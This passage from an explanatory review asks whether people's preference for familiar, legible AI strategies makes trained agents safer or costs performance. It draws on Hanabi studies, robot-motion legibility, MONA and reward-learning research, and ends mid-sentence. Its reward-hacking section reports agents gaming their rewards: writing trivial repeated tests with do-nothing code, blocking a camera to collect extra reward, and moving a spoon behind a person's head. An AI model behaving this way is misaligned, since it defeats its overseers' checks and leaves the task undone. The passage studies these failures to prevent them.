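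The 29 participants played three games with each partner after a practice game, without knowing which was which. Scores did not differ detectably between the partners ($p=0.709$, so chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the observed one). Yet participants favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about which partner they preferred, trusted or understood better, and which was the better player. They were divided only on which partner demanded more mental effort.

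The sample is too small to prove that the two partners were equally successful, but a gap in success is unlikely to explain the preference. The three participants who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play totalled 57, 68 and 70 over three games with it, against 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three gave the strongest possible answer in favour of SmartBot, even though they had done much worse with it.

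The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. This fits a preference for conventional play better than one for human-like play in general. Experienced players know what a hint is supposed to mean and notice when a partner ignores it, whereas novices have fewer expectations. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Other-Play's training does not always prevent private conventions. Some versions of the agent use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card, which a person would need to watch many games to work out.

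### Eight partners and 241 players

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Each of 241 participants played with two of eight agents, four games with each, and the first game with each agent didn't count. Participants earned more money for higher scores. After each set of games, they answered six questions about teamwork, such as whether they understood the agent's intentions and trusted it to do the right thing. The answers added up to a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

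The researchers also had the agents play thousands of games with each other. The table covers six of the eight:

| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score with other kinds of agent | Discards a card it knows is playable | Plays a card it knows is unplayable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 | 0.4% of turns | 0.8% |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 16.1 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
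| Off-Belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 13.5 | under 0.1% | 1.0% |
| RandomBot | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.1% | 0.1% |

RandomBot picks any legal move. Any-Play, like Other-Play, is a learned agent intended to work with unfamiliar partners.

The score that a person and an agent achieved together only weakly predicted the teamwork rating. The correlation was 0.35 with RandomBot included and 0.20 without it, and at 0.20 the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Ten extra points in the game went with only about two extra points on the rating. The correlation may be low partly because a score over three games depends heavily on the luck of the cards, and this noise weakens the correlation. So people may care about success more than the correlation suggests, but success clearly isn't all they care about.

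Participants disliked moves that looked irrational. They could press a button to mark a partner's move as "questionable". The agent had enough information to tell that the card was unplayable in 43% of the plays they marked, and that it was playable in 13% of the discards. Excluding RandomBot, each additional percentage point of such discards was associated with a 9-point drop in the teamwork rating. That slope is an extrapolation, since none of these agents made the mistake on more than 0.5% of turns. Such mistakes also don't clearly explain why people disliked Other-Play, which discarded playable cards less often than SmartBot and played unplayable ones only slightly more often.

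Most of these moves are real mistakes, at least in the short term, so people have some reason to rate them lower. But a move can look like a mistake and prove useful later, as Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo did. In Hanabi, people avoid discarding a 5 because it makes a perfect score impossible, but Kantack's agent learned that giving up on a 5 can raise the average score when the 5's pile is far from complete.

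### Learned agents that people liked

The Off-Belief agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings, although they had learned without any human games. This suggests that people don't simply prefer human-like play. Off-Belief training starts with an agent that relies only on what the game and the hints literally reveal and doesn't guess what its partner is trying to convey. Each later agent learns to play with the one before it, so its habits build on the literal meaning of the hints. A person can therefore understand such an agent without having played with it before.

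These ratings don't isolate people's preferences between equally successful agents, because people also scored more with the Off-Belief agents than with Other-Play and Any-Play. The evidence comparing SmartBot with Other-Play is less consistent. Siu and colleagues describe the two agents' ratings as comparable in their main discussion, but write in an appendix that Other-Play and Any-Play were rated markedly lower than the other agents. The larger study therefore gives only uncertain support to the preference for SmartBot found in 2021.

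In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students played Hanabi with another person, with an agent whose rules came from human play, and with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. On a scale from 1 to 6 for how cooperative the partner seemed, the person averaged 4.1, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4. The gap between the two agents may reflect mistakes rather than a preference for human-like play, because the learned agent had trained with a single partner and such agents tend to make more mistakes with anyone else. Attig and colleagues had not yet linked the ratings to performance in the game. They also told participants whether each partner was human before asking for ratings, which may have raised the human partner's score.

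The most human-like partner may not be the most useful one. Kantack first fitted an agent to 376 of his own decisions, and it chose the same move as he had 64% of the time. He then trained a second agent to score as highly as possible when playing with the first. The second agent departed from his style and scored better with the human-like agent than a copy of that agent did. In a competition with 21 human players, the second agent averaged 16.5 points and won by about 4.

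### Why people might prefer the familiar

Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge information that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues base their hypothesis on this research. If ease of processing explains why evaluators prefer familiar strategies, that preference is weak evidence of an answer's quality, and evaluators should come to like an unfamiliar strategy more just from seeing it more often. The HelpSteer data are consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

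A second possibility is that familiar behaviour helps people coordinate. In Hanabi, a partner who follows known conventions lets a player act on hints that would otherwise be ambiguous. This explains why experience mattered so much in the 2021 study. But if it were the whole explanation, people should have scored better with SmartBot, and they didn't. The benefit might take more than three games to appear, or people might value understanding what their partner is doing even when it doesn't raise their score. Coordination explains less about chatbots, where the evaluator usually just reads the answer, though a conventional layout does make an answer quicker to use.

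Familiarity can also be a sign of quality. Methods often become common because they work, so an evaluator with only a few seconds may reasonably trust them. Nik Khah and Bahreini found some support for this when they tried to produce less predictable stories that were still good. The more predictable story came out better in six of eight pairs. Three of the less predictable stories scored very low and contained breaks in logic. Only one of the more predictable stories scored that low; it read fluently but seems to have strayed from its prompt. The researchers judged the stories themselves, without knowing which was which, and had picked four of the pairs for being especially far apart. Eight pairs are too few to settle the matter, but they show how a preference for predictable writing could simply be a preference for stories that make sense.

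If evaluators treat familiarity as a sign of quality, showing them the actual results should weaken their preference for it. The three Hanabi players who scored far more with Other-Play had seen their results and still strongly preferred SmartBot, so for them familiarity was not just a sign of success. For the written answers, it is not yet known how much each explanation contributes, because the correctness ratings don't measure enough of the answers' quality.

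### From ratings to training

None of these studies trained an agent on the ratings it collected, so they show what people prefer but not what an agent would learn from those preferences. The Hanabi players rated a partner after playing several complete games together. An evaluator who compares short clips of other people's games would see less of the strategy and have no stake in the result. A reward model trained on such comparisons might then reward one visible habit, such as always playing a card that a hint singles out, whether or not the habit helps the team.

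Siu and colleagues hope to avoid collecting human feedback during training, which would take far more games than people could play. They suggest rewarding agents for both the score and measurable features of play that go with high ratings. One candidate is how varied an agent's moves are, which had a correlation of 0.30 with the teamwork rating when they left out RandomBot. That is higher than the correlation for the score, but it rests on only seven agents. An agent trained to maximise variety alone would also play like RandomBot, which had the most varied moves and the lowest rating.

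## Whether preferring strategies people can follow makes agents safer

Hanabi players cared about both the score and being able to follow their partner's play. If evaluators have the same preference when they train an agent, the agent should learn strategies that people can follow, which should make it easier for them to notice when it does something harmful.

A strategy is *legible* if an evaluator can tell what the agent is doing and why. Familiar strategies are often legible, but research on robot arms shows that the movement people expect is sometimes not the one they can read most easily.

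### Legible and predictable motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties:

- *Legible* motion lets an observer who doesn't know the robot's goal work it out quickly and confidently.
- *Predictable* motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

Suppose two objects stand close together on a table, and a robot is reaching for the one on the right. An observer who knows the target expects the hand to go straight to it. But a straight reach for one object looks at first much like a straight reach for the other, so an observer who doesn't know the target can identify it sooner if the hand swings out to the right.

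Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn this into a formula. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, so a goal seems likely if the motion so far is an efficient way of reaching it:

$$P(G\mid \xi)\;\propto\;P(G)\,\frac{e^{-C(\xi)-V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}$$

Here $\xi$ is the path so far, from the start $S$ to the hand's current position $Q$, and $C(\xi)$ is its cost. $V_G(Q)$ and $V_G(S)$ are the costs of the cheapest paths to the goal $G$ from $Q$ and from $S$. $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. A motion's legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the motion, with more weight on the early part.

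For example, let the cost be the distance in centimetres. The objects are 40 cm in front of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. When the hand has gone 10 cm forward on the straight path to the right-hand object, it is 30.9 cm from that object and 32.5 cm from the left-hand one, so the observer is 83% sure of the target. If the hand is instead 8 cm to the right of its starting point by then, the distances are 30.1 and 35.0 cm, and the observer is 99% sure. The detour makes the whole path 1.6 cm longer.

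Dragan and Srinivasa tested these ideas on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot and a person. Some viewers rated how well a path matched their expectations, and others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. The straight path matched expectations better for the dot and the person, but not for the robot. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to move, each described a different path. The wider path helped viewers identify the target. They averaged 6.75 on a score combining speed and correctness, compared with 5.73 for the straight path and 2.5 for random guessing. The differences in expectation ratings and identification scores were both small.

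Too much exaggeration confuses people. In a further test, 90 people saw only the first half of the dot's motion. They were more confident and more often right after a moderate swing than after a straight path or an extreme swing. After the extreme swing, they were also more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

Evaluators usually know the task because their instructions state it, so when they prefer behaviour that matches their expectations, they favour predictable motion. Legible motion matters more for safety, because an overseer has to notice when an agent is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. The evaluators' preference helps with this only to the extent that predictable behaviour is also legible.

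### An argument in four premises

The argument that the preference makes agents safer needs four premises:

1. When people choose between equally successful strategies, their choices express wishes that the score omits.
2. People spot harm more reliably in strategies they can follow.
3. Training on people's approval keeps the agent to such strategies.
4. The agent keeps to them in new environments.

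### Wishes that the score omits

The two-legged Walker supports the first premise. Its score didn't measure how the robot walked, and the evaluators' choices added that criterion. In Montezuma's Revenge, evaluators rated clips lower when the character died, although deaths don't affect the game's score.

Other choices reveal much less about what people want from the result. When people rate answers as equally correct, they tend to prefer the ones with more typical wording, and three Hanabi players strongly preferred the partner they had scored far lower with. The reward model learns from both casual tastes and carefully considered preferences.

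This problem is smaller than it seems, because developers can benefit from the informative choices without losing performance, as long as the strategies really are equally successful.

A more serious limitation is that people can express a wish by choosing only if the options differ in what they care about. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) discusses a similar problem with feedback in which a person moves a robot arm to correct its path. People cannot use such a correction to ask the robot to keep a cup away from a laptop, because moving the arm leaves both objects where they are. Similarly, if the cup stands beside the laptop in every clip, evaluators cannot object to its position by preferring one clip to another. They also cannot vote against a harm too rare to appear in any clip. Tie-breaking preferences are thus better suited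 to conveying wishes about visible habits, such as a gait, than about rare accidents.

### Spotting harm

AlphaGo's Move 37 baffled top Go players before it proved brilliant. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain why strategies people don't understand can be risky. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good one. In most other tasks, a baffling strategy that earns a high reward could be better than anything people have thought of, or it could exploit a mistake in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which.

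People can plausibly spot harm more easily in strategies they can follow, but there is little direct evidence for this. Dragan and Srinivasa measured how soon people recognised a motion's target, but none of the motions was harmful. People may also object to reasonable moves. In Siu and colleagues' Hanabi study, more than half of the agent's plays that people marked as questionable were not clear mistakes given what the agent knew.

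A strategy can also be easy to follow at every step and still be harmful as a whole. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues call it *multi-step* if at least two of the agent's actions have to work together to earn the reward. For example, an agent might write tests for a program and then write the program. Someone who checks the tests one at a time may find each one clear and correct but miss that they are so easy that a broken program passes them all.

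Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to prevent such hacks even if nobody can spot them. They change the training so that the agent gains nothing by preparing a hack that its overseer doesn't foresee.

### Keeping the agent to strategies people approve of

In ordinary training, a tie-breaking preference is a weak safeguard. Agents often adopt a harmful strategy because it scores higher, and a slight preference for a harmless one won't outweigh the difference in score.

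Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a$ with the highest total of immediate and expected later rewards:

$$a_i=\arg\max_a\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), replaces the sum of later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

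$$a_i=\arg\max_a\big(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

$r^I$ is the immediate reward. $r^A$, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. The agent gets credit for setting up a later reward only if the overseer expects the action to be useful. The agent can still learn long plans, but the overseer has to see the value of each step.

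#### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA on a two-step programming task. The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to solve it. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The code's score was the share of those tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers also told the agent that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

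One experiment compared MONA with ordinary training, using the same rewards for both. In ordinary training, but not in MONA, the code's score also influenced which tests the agent learned to write.

The tests' score has a weight of 0.1 relative to the code's score. As a simplified example that ignores the length penalty, suppose that a thorough set of tests and a trivial one are both fully correct, and that the agent's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, which gives 0.7 for the thorough set and 1.1 for the trivial set, so it favours trivial tests. In MONA, both sets earn 0.1 at the first step, so the agent has no incentive to make its tests easier.

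After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. This code was eight characters shorter than calling Python's sorting function, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the agent usually repeated one test and wrote code that always returned the same value.

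The MONA agent simply called the sorting function. Over ten runs with each method, ordinary training led to higher measured reward, but the MONA agents' code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both kinds of agent tried multi-step hacks during training, but only the ordinary agents learned to rely on them.

#### The camera experiment

Farquhar and colleagues also used Camera Dropbox, a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent's task is to push one box into the hole. A camera faces the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box fall in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step. If it first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can get both into the hole, for a reward of 2 before step penalties. The second box adds as much reward as 100 steps take away, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps,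 so cheating earns more whenever the agent has time to finish.

A program supplied the approval by calculating, for each situation, how well an agent would do from there if it performed the task as intended. With these exact forecasts and a planning horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera.

The researchers then added random errors to the forecasts. The agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without cheating. In another test, they started with an agent that always cheated, and MONA training taught it the intended behaviour.

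Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports figures from the results that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the full training, so these figures are not an independent replication.

Heath also replaced the exact forecasts with learned ones, which are closer to what a reward model trained on human judgements could provide. One classifier estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the chance that it would lead to cheating. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original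 experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that seldom completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so it is still unclear whether learned approval prevents cheating in a capable agent.

#### What MONA leaves unsolved

Both experiments are good evidence that optimising one step at a time can prevent multi-step hacks. But their overseers were programs, so the experiments are not good evidence that people would approve of the right steps.

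People could supply the approval, for example by comparing proposed actions. Knox and colleagues found that evaluators consider where a decision leads as well as the reward in a clip, so their comparisons may reflect some of the foresight that MONA needs. But people would have to compare the actions before anyone saw the results. Christiano and colleagues' evaluators judged clips of what had already happened, and the agent optimised the resulting scores over many steps.

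Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for an overseer to judge an agent's actions. In the strictest, she approves an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. In a looser version, which they expect to be the right choice in many cases, she predicts how useful the action will be when the agent continues the task. At the other extreme, she watches the whole attempt and bases her approval on the final reward, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Approval that depends more on actual outcomes gives the agent more room to learn hacks that the overseer doesn't understand.

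MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. A chatbot can likewise flatter a user in a single answer. When developers train a chatbot on separate answers, each answer is already one step, so MONA would change little. MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to make an action look good to the overseer.

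MONA also keeps agents from learning some good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues think Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because people did not foresee its value. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will still do at least as well as the expert, and possibly better. But it will usually earn less measured reward than an agent trained in the ordinary way.

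MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't use multi-step hacks. The first part of a hack might happen to look useful, or the agent might have a tendency to cheat from another part of its training. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They thought developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems, and proposed MONA mainly for future systems whose strategies people can't reliably evaluate.

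### New environments

Even if an agent uses only strategies that people can follow during training, it may behave differently elsewhere. Suppose that on flat ground, every two-legged robot keeps its torso upright and every one-legged robot leans. Evaluators choose the two-legged robot in 95% of comparisons, which gives a reward gap of 2.94. They might want the robot to use both legs, to stay upright, or both. The reward model could represent these wishes as

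$$r=w_{\text{legs}}\,L+w_{\text{torso}}\,U$$

where $L$ is 1 if the robot uses both legs and $U$ is 1 if its torso is upright, and each is 0 otherwise. Any two weights that add up to 2.94 fit the comparisons equally well.

Now suppose the robot has to climb a steep slope, where it can either walk on two legs while leaning or hop on one leg while upright. The reward gap between these options is $w_{\text{legs}}-w_{\text{torso}}$:

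| Weight on two legs | Weight on upright torso | Predicted choice of two legs on flat ground | Predicted choice of two legs on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.94 | 95% | 5% |

More comparisons on flat ground would not help choose between these reward models. Penalising large weights, a common training technique, would favour the middle row whatever the evaluators wanted. If the agent then trained on the slope with a weak KL penalty, the first reward model would almost always make it walk on two legs, and the last would almost always make it hop.

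The same problem arises if evaluators choose the two-legged gait because they can follow it. The reward model receives information about legs and torsos, but not about how well a person understands the robot. It may therefore learn to reward a particular gait, and the agent may keep walking that way where people can no longer tell what it is trying to do.

#### When wishes and cues come apart

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that separate what a person wants from a cue that accompanies it in training. In the main example, a person wants a robot to pick up a large box. In training, the large box is always red and the small one blue, so a reward model can predict every choice from colour alone. In the test, the colours are swapped, and a model that learned to reward red favours the small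 box.

Their solution is to record a short reason with each comparison, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, $\psi$, and the reward model represents the robot's behaviour as a list of the same length, $\phi$. The method splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel$$

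Training makes the first part explain the person's choice. In one version, it also pushes the rest to add the same amount to each behaviour's reward, so that colour can't explain the choice.

Adding people's reasons for their preferences made the reward models up to 1.5 times as accurate when the cues changed, and the resulting policies performed up to twice as well on new tasks. This is good evidence that a reason can supply information missing from a comparison. But the method depends on people knowing why they prefer something. An evaluator who likes a gait because it looks normal might say that it looks steadier, and the reward model would learn to reward steadiness instead of a normal-looking gait.

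Ngui and colleagues tried changing the scene instead. In their simulation, a robot arm has to avoid a laptop but can ignore the cup beside it. When the feedback consisted of moving the arm away, all four models they tested learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the researchers kept the arm's path fixed and moved the laptop away, one model learned roughly the right rule, two learned to avoid too large an area, and the fourth failed to connect the rule with the laptop. The researchers generated all the feedback themselves, so it is not yet clear how well ordinary users would do this.

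The researchers also used a kind of tie label in another task, where the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. They marked the robot's movements with a closed cup as "no preference", and two of the models then learned almost perfectly that a closed cup didn't matter. The same approach could help with the walking robot. If evaluators declared a tie between an upright two-legged robot and a leaning one, the reward model would learn to give the torso no weight. But evaluators couldn't make that comparison on flat ground in the example, because every two-legged robot there is upright.

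#### When the agent creates new situations itself

An agent can leave the conditions covered by its training comparisons without moving to a new environment. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. A program made the comparisons using the true reward. The reward models predicted new comparisons accurately, but agents trained on them often failed:

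| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost all the recorded attempts brought the spoon to the mouth from in front of the face. The reward model learned to reward a lower value of the spoon's position relative to the mouth, rather than a smaller distance from it. That value is negative behind the mouth, so moving the spoon behind the person's head earned more reward than feeding the person. In the reaching task, fast movement coincided with slightly higher rewards in the recordings, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin.

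The reward models scored the failing agents above those trained on the true reward, so poor learning by the agents doesn't explain these failures. A program made every comparison, so human taste doesn't explain them either. Adding simulated human errors made the failures worse. With two of the four kinds of error, the reward model was at least as accurate on new comparisons as one trained on perfect labels, but the agent performed far worse. High accuracy on comparisons like those in training is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep to the strategies people preferred.

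Removing information from the reward model's input can help or hurt the agent. Removing joint angles and speeds greatly improved the reaching agent, because the true reward didn't depend on them. But in the feeding task, hiding the food from the reward model cut success from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. A developer therefore has to know which information matters before removing any.

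Learned rewards sometimes still work when conditions change. In one experiment in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), the researchers added a second goal to a simple grid. The reward model's outputs changed substantially, but it still produced a good policy. They regard this as luck, since many reward functions can lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that some learned rewards could not train a new agent from scratch even in the original environment, and they recommend testing for this.

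Even with a correct reward, the policy can learn the wrong cue. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can learn to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and the difference shows only when the coin is somewhere else.

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons in the new environment. On the slope, evaluators could compare the leaning two-legged robot with the upright one-legged one, and their choices would show which reward model was closest to what they wanted. Tien and colleagues also suggest collecting feedback as the agent reaches new situations. The agent's safety then depends on people continuing to check its behaviour, and they may have to check it before the agent can cause harm there.

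## What is lost when the less familiar strategy is better

Evaluators who reject strategies they can't follow may reject the best one. If the strategies are equally successful, this doesn't lower measured task performance. It does so only if the unfamiliar strategy is already somewhat better, as in a near-tie, or would have become better with practice.

### How much success a style bonus can outweigh

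Suppose evaluators prefer a success to a failure in 95% of comparisons, and a familiar success to an unfamiliar one in 70%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to reward gaps of 2.94 and 0.85, the second of which is in effect a bonus for style. Let $p_F$ and $p_U$ be the success rates of the familiar and unfamiliar strategies.

If the reward model pays the bonus whether or not an attempt succeeds, the unfamiliar strategy earns more only when

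$$2.94\,p_U > 2.94\,p_F + 0.85, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_U - p_F > \frac{0.85}{2.94}\approx 0.29$$

Training therefore favours the familiar strategy unless the unfamiliar one succeeds about 29 percentage points more often. If the reward model gives the bonus only on success, training favours the unfamiliar strategy only when $2.94\,p_U > 3.79\,p_F$. It would then favour a familiar strategy that succeeds 74% of the time over an unfamiliar one that succeeds 95% of the time.

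Which case applies depends on how evaluators judge failures. If they also prefer familiar failures to unfamiliar ones 70% of the time, the reward model learns to add the bonus whether or not the attempt succeeds. If all failures look equally bad to them, it learns to add the bonus only when the attempt succeeds.

| Success rate of the familiar strategy | Rate the unfamiliar one must exceed, bonus always paid | Rate it must exceed, bonus paid only on success |
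|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 64% |
| 60% | 89% | 77% |
| 70% | 99% | 90% |
| 80% | impossible | impossible |

An evaluator would have trouble noticing the loss, because each choice looks reasonable to someone who watches one pair at a time and never sees the success rates. For example, suppose a familiar strategy succeeds 80% of the time and an unfamiliar one 95%, with the bonus always applied. In 76% of pairs both attempts succeed, so the evaluator chooses on style. The familiar strategy wins about 60% of all comparisons, although it fails four times as often. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that uses both equally, the best policy uses the familiar strategy in 98% of attempts and succeeds just over 80% of the time. Rewarding success alone would have raised the success rate to about 95%.

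If a developer scores style separately and cuts the style bonus to a tenth of its size, the bonus outweighs a difference of only 3 percentage points in success rate. It still affects the choice between equally successful strategies. With $\beta=0.1$, an agent that starts out using both equally often would end up using the familiar one 70% of the time, the same rate at which evaluators prefer it.

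Strategies that need practice are at a greater disadvantage. Suppose the familiar strategy starts at 60% success and can reach 80%, while the unfamiliar one starts at 40% and can reach 95%. Even a reward for success alone works against the unfamiliar strategy early on. At the starting rates, with $\beta=0.1$, the best policy would try it about once in 360 attempts, or about once in 1.7 million with the style bonus. Real training approaches these figures gradually, so the agent gets some practice with it first, but it may not get enough.

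### Move 37

A well-known case of experts misjudging an unfamiliar strategy comes from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in Seoul. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from two DeepMind researchers who followed the match.

In the second game of AlphaGo's Seoul match, its 37th move was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players learn from a young age to play this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was in Seoul, says players were so shocked that they thought the operator might have made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was watching in DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the moves. Baker knew both Go and AlphaGo's technology well, but he paused at this move before trying to work out the reason for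 it. For the next hour or two, the people in the room were unsure how the game would go. AlphaGo won, and Silver credits the move for the win.

AlphaGo could learn to play such moves because it was rewarded for winning. Silver describes its training as millions of small discoveries. The program played against itself, kept whatever worked and built on it, and no person had to approve of its moves.

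If experts had compared Move 37 with a conventional move before the game continued, most would probably have chosen the conventional one. An agent trained on such comparisons would have learned to avoid Move 37. But nobody ran that experiment, and the example doesn't show that comparisons must fail. Judges who saw the rest of the game might have approved of the move, and Silver reports that players now consider it reasonable. Those judges would have needed to see far more than the short clips used in the 2017 experiments, which are long enough to show a robot falling over but too short to show how a Go move affects the rest of the game.

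Move 37 is famous because it worked, but most moves that look like mistakes to experts are mistakes. Even so, a sensible rule can exclude a good strategy, as an example from poker shows. Noam Brown led the team behind Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017. Libratus often "overbet", sometimes betting everything it had on a pot of $100 or $200. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown explains that strong players had long ignored large overbets because bad players made them for no reason. An evaluator who marked down overbets would have been right about most human players but wrong about Libratus, which chose the right hands for them. Overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

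An unfamiliar strategy can take time to overtake the familiar one. During 40 days of training, AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, discovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, and later dropped some of them for sequences of its own. A bonus for human-looking play might have kept it at the earlier stage, when its play would have looked best to an expert.

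We can't tell from these games how much a preference for familiar strategies usually reduces performance. The games have exact rules for winning, and nobody trained a second agent on human comparisons in any of them to see how much worse it played.

### Costs measured on simulated robots

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions as code. For each task, GPT-4 wrote 16 functions per round. The system trained a robot on each one, kept the function whose robot did best on the task measure, and asked GPT-4 to improve it. One task was to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible.

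In a second version, a person watched the robot and told GPT-4 in everyday language what to change. The researchers then showed 20 uninvolved students one video from each version in random order. Fifteen preferred the robot trained with human feedback, although it was about 26% slower, with a forward speed of 5.58 compared with 7.53. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

The viewers clearly liked something other than speed, but that preference may not account for the whole 26% loss of speed. The faster robot came from a search through five rounds of 16 reward functions, repeated five times, which selected for speed throughout. With human feedback, GPT-4 wrote only one reward function per round, so some of the difference may come from the smaller search. The experiment also compares only two robots, neither of which was trained on the 20 viewers' choices.

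*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test, because people's choices steered the training. GPT-4 again wrote reward functions, six per round for five rounds. In each round, a volunteer with no experience of the task watched videos of the robots trained with the six functions and picked the best and the worst. The language model used these choices to write the next six functions. In a second condition, a program picked the best and the worst using the task score. A third condition produced the same number of functions without feedback. The table gives the best score in each condition, and higher is always better. The quadcopter's score is negative because it measures how far the robot is from its target.

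| Task | No feedback | Program chooses by score | People choose from videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, hovering at a point | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Four-legged Ant, running | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid, running | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow robot hand, turning an object | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro robot hand, turning an object | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

On four tasks, scores were 4% to 19% lower when people chose than when the program did, while on the quadcopter they were slightly higher. The average improvement over no feedback was about 18% with people and 27% with the program. These differences are uncertain because the gap between people and the program exceeded the typical variation between runs only on the Shadow hand, and because the two conditions used different versions of GPT-4.

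Taste may not explain much of the gap either. A text of the paper on HackerNoon describes one volunteer's first round with the running humanoid. The six robots' scores, which the volunteer couldn't see, were 0.593, 2.744, 4.520, 0.192, 2.517 and 5.937. The volunteer judged the robots by speed and correctly saw that two were fastest, but picked the one that scored 4.520 over the one that scored 5.937. This seems to have been an apparent tie, in which the volunteer wanted the faster robot but couldn't tell which it was. Showing volunteers the measured speed would probably have helped more than correcting for a preference for familiar gaits.

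### Costs measured on language models

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and readers may want to be able to follow it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one such model, R1-Zero, almost entirely on whether its final answers were correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

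For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language:

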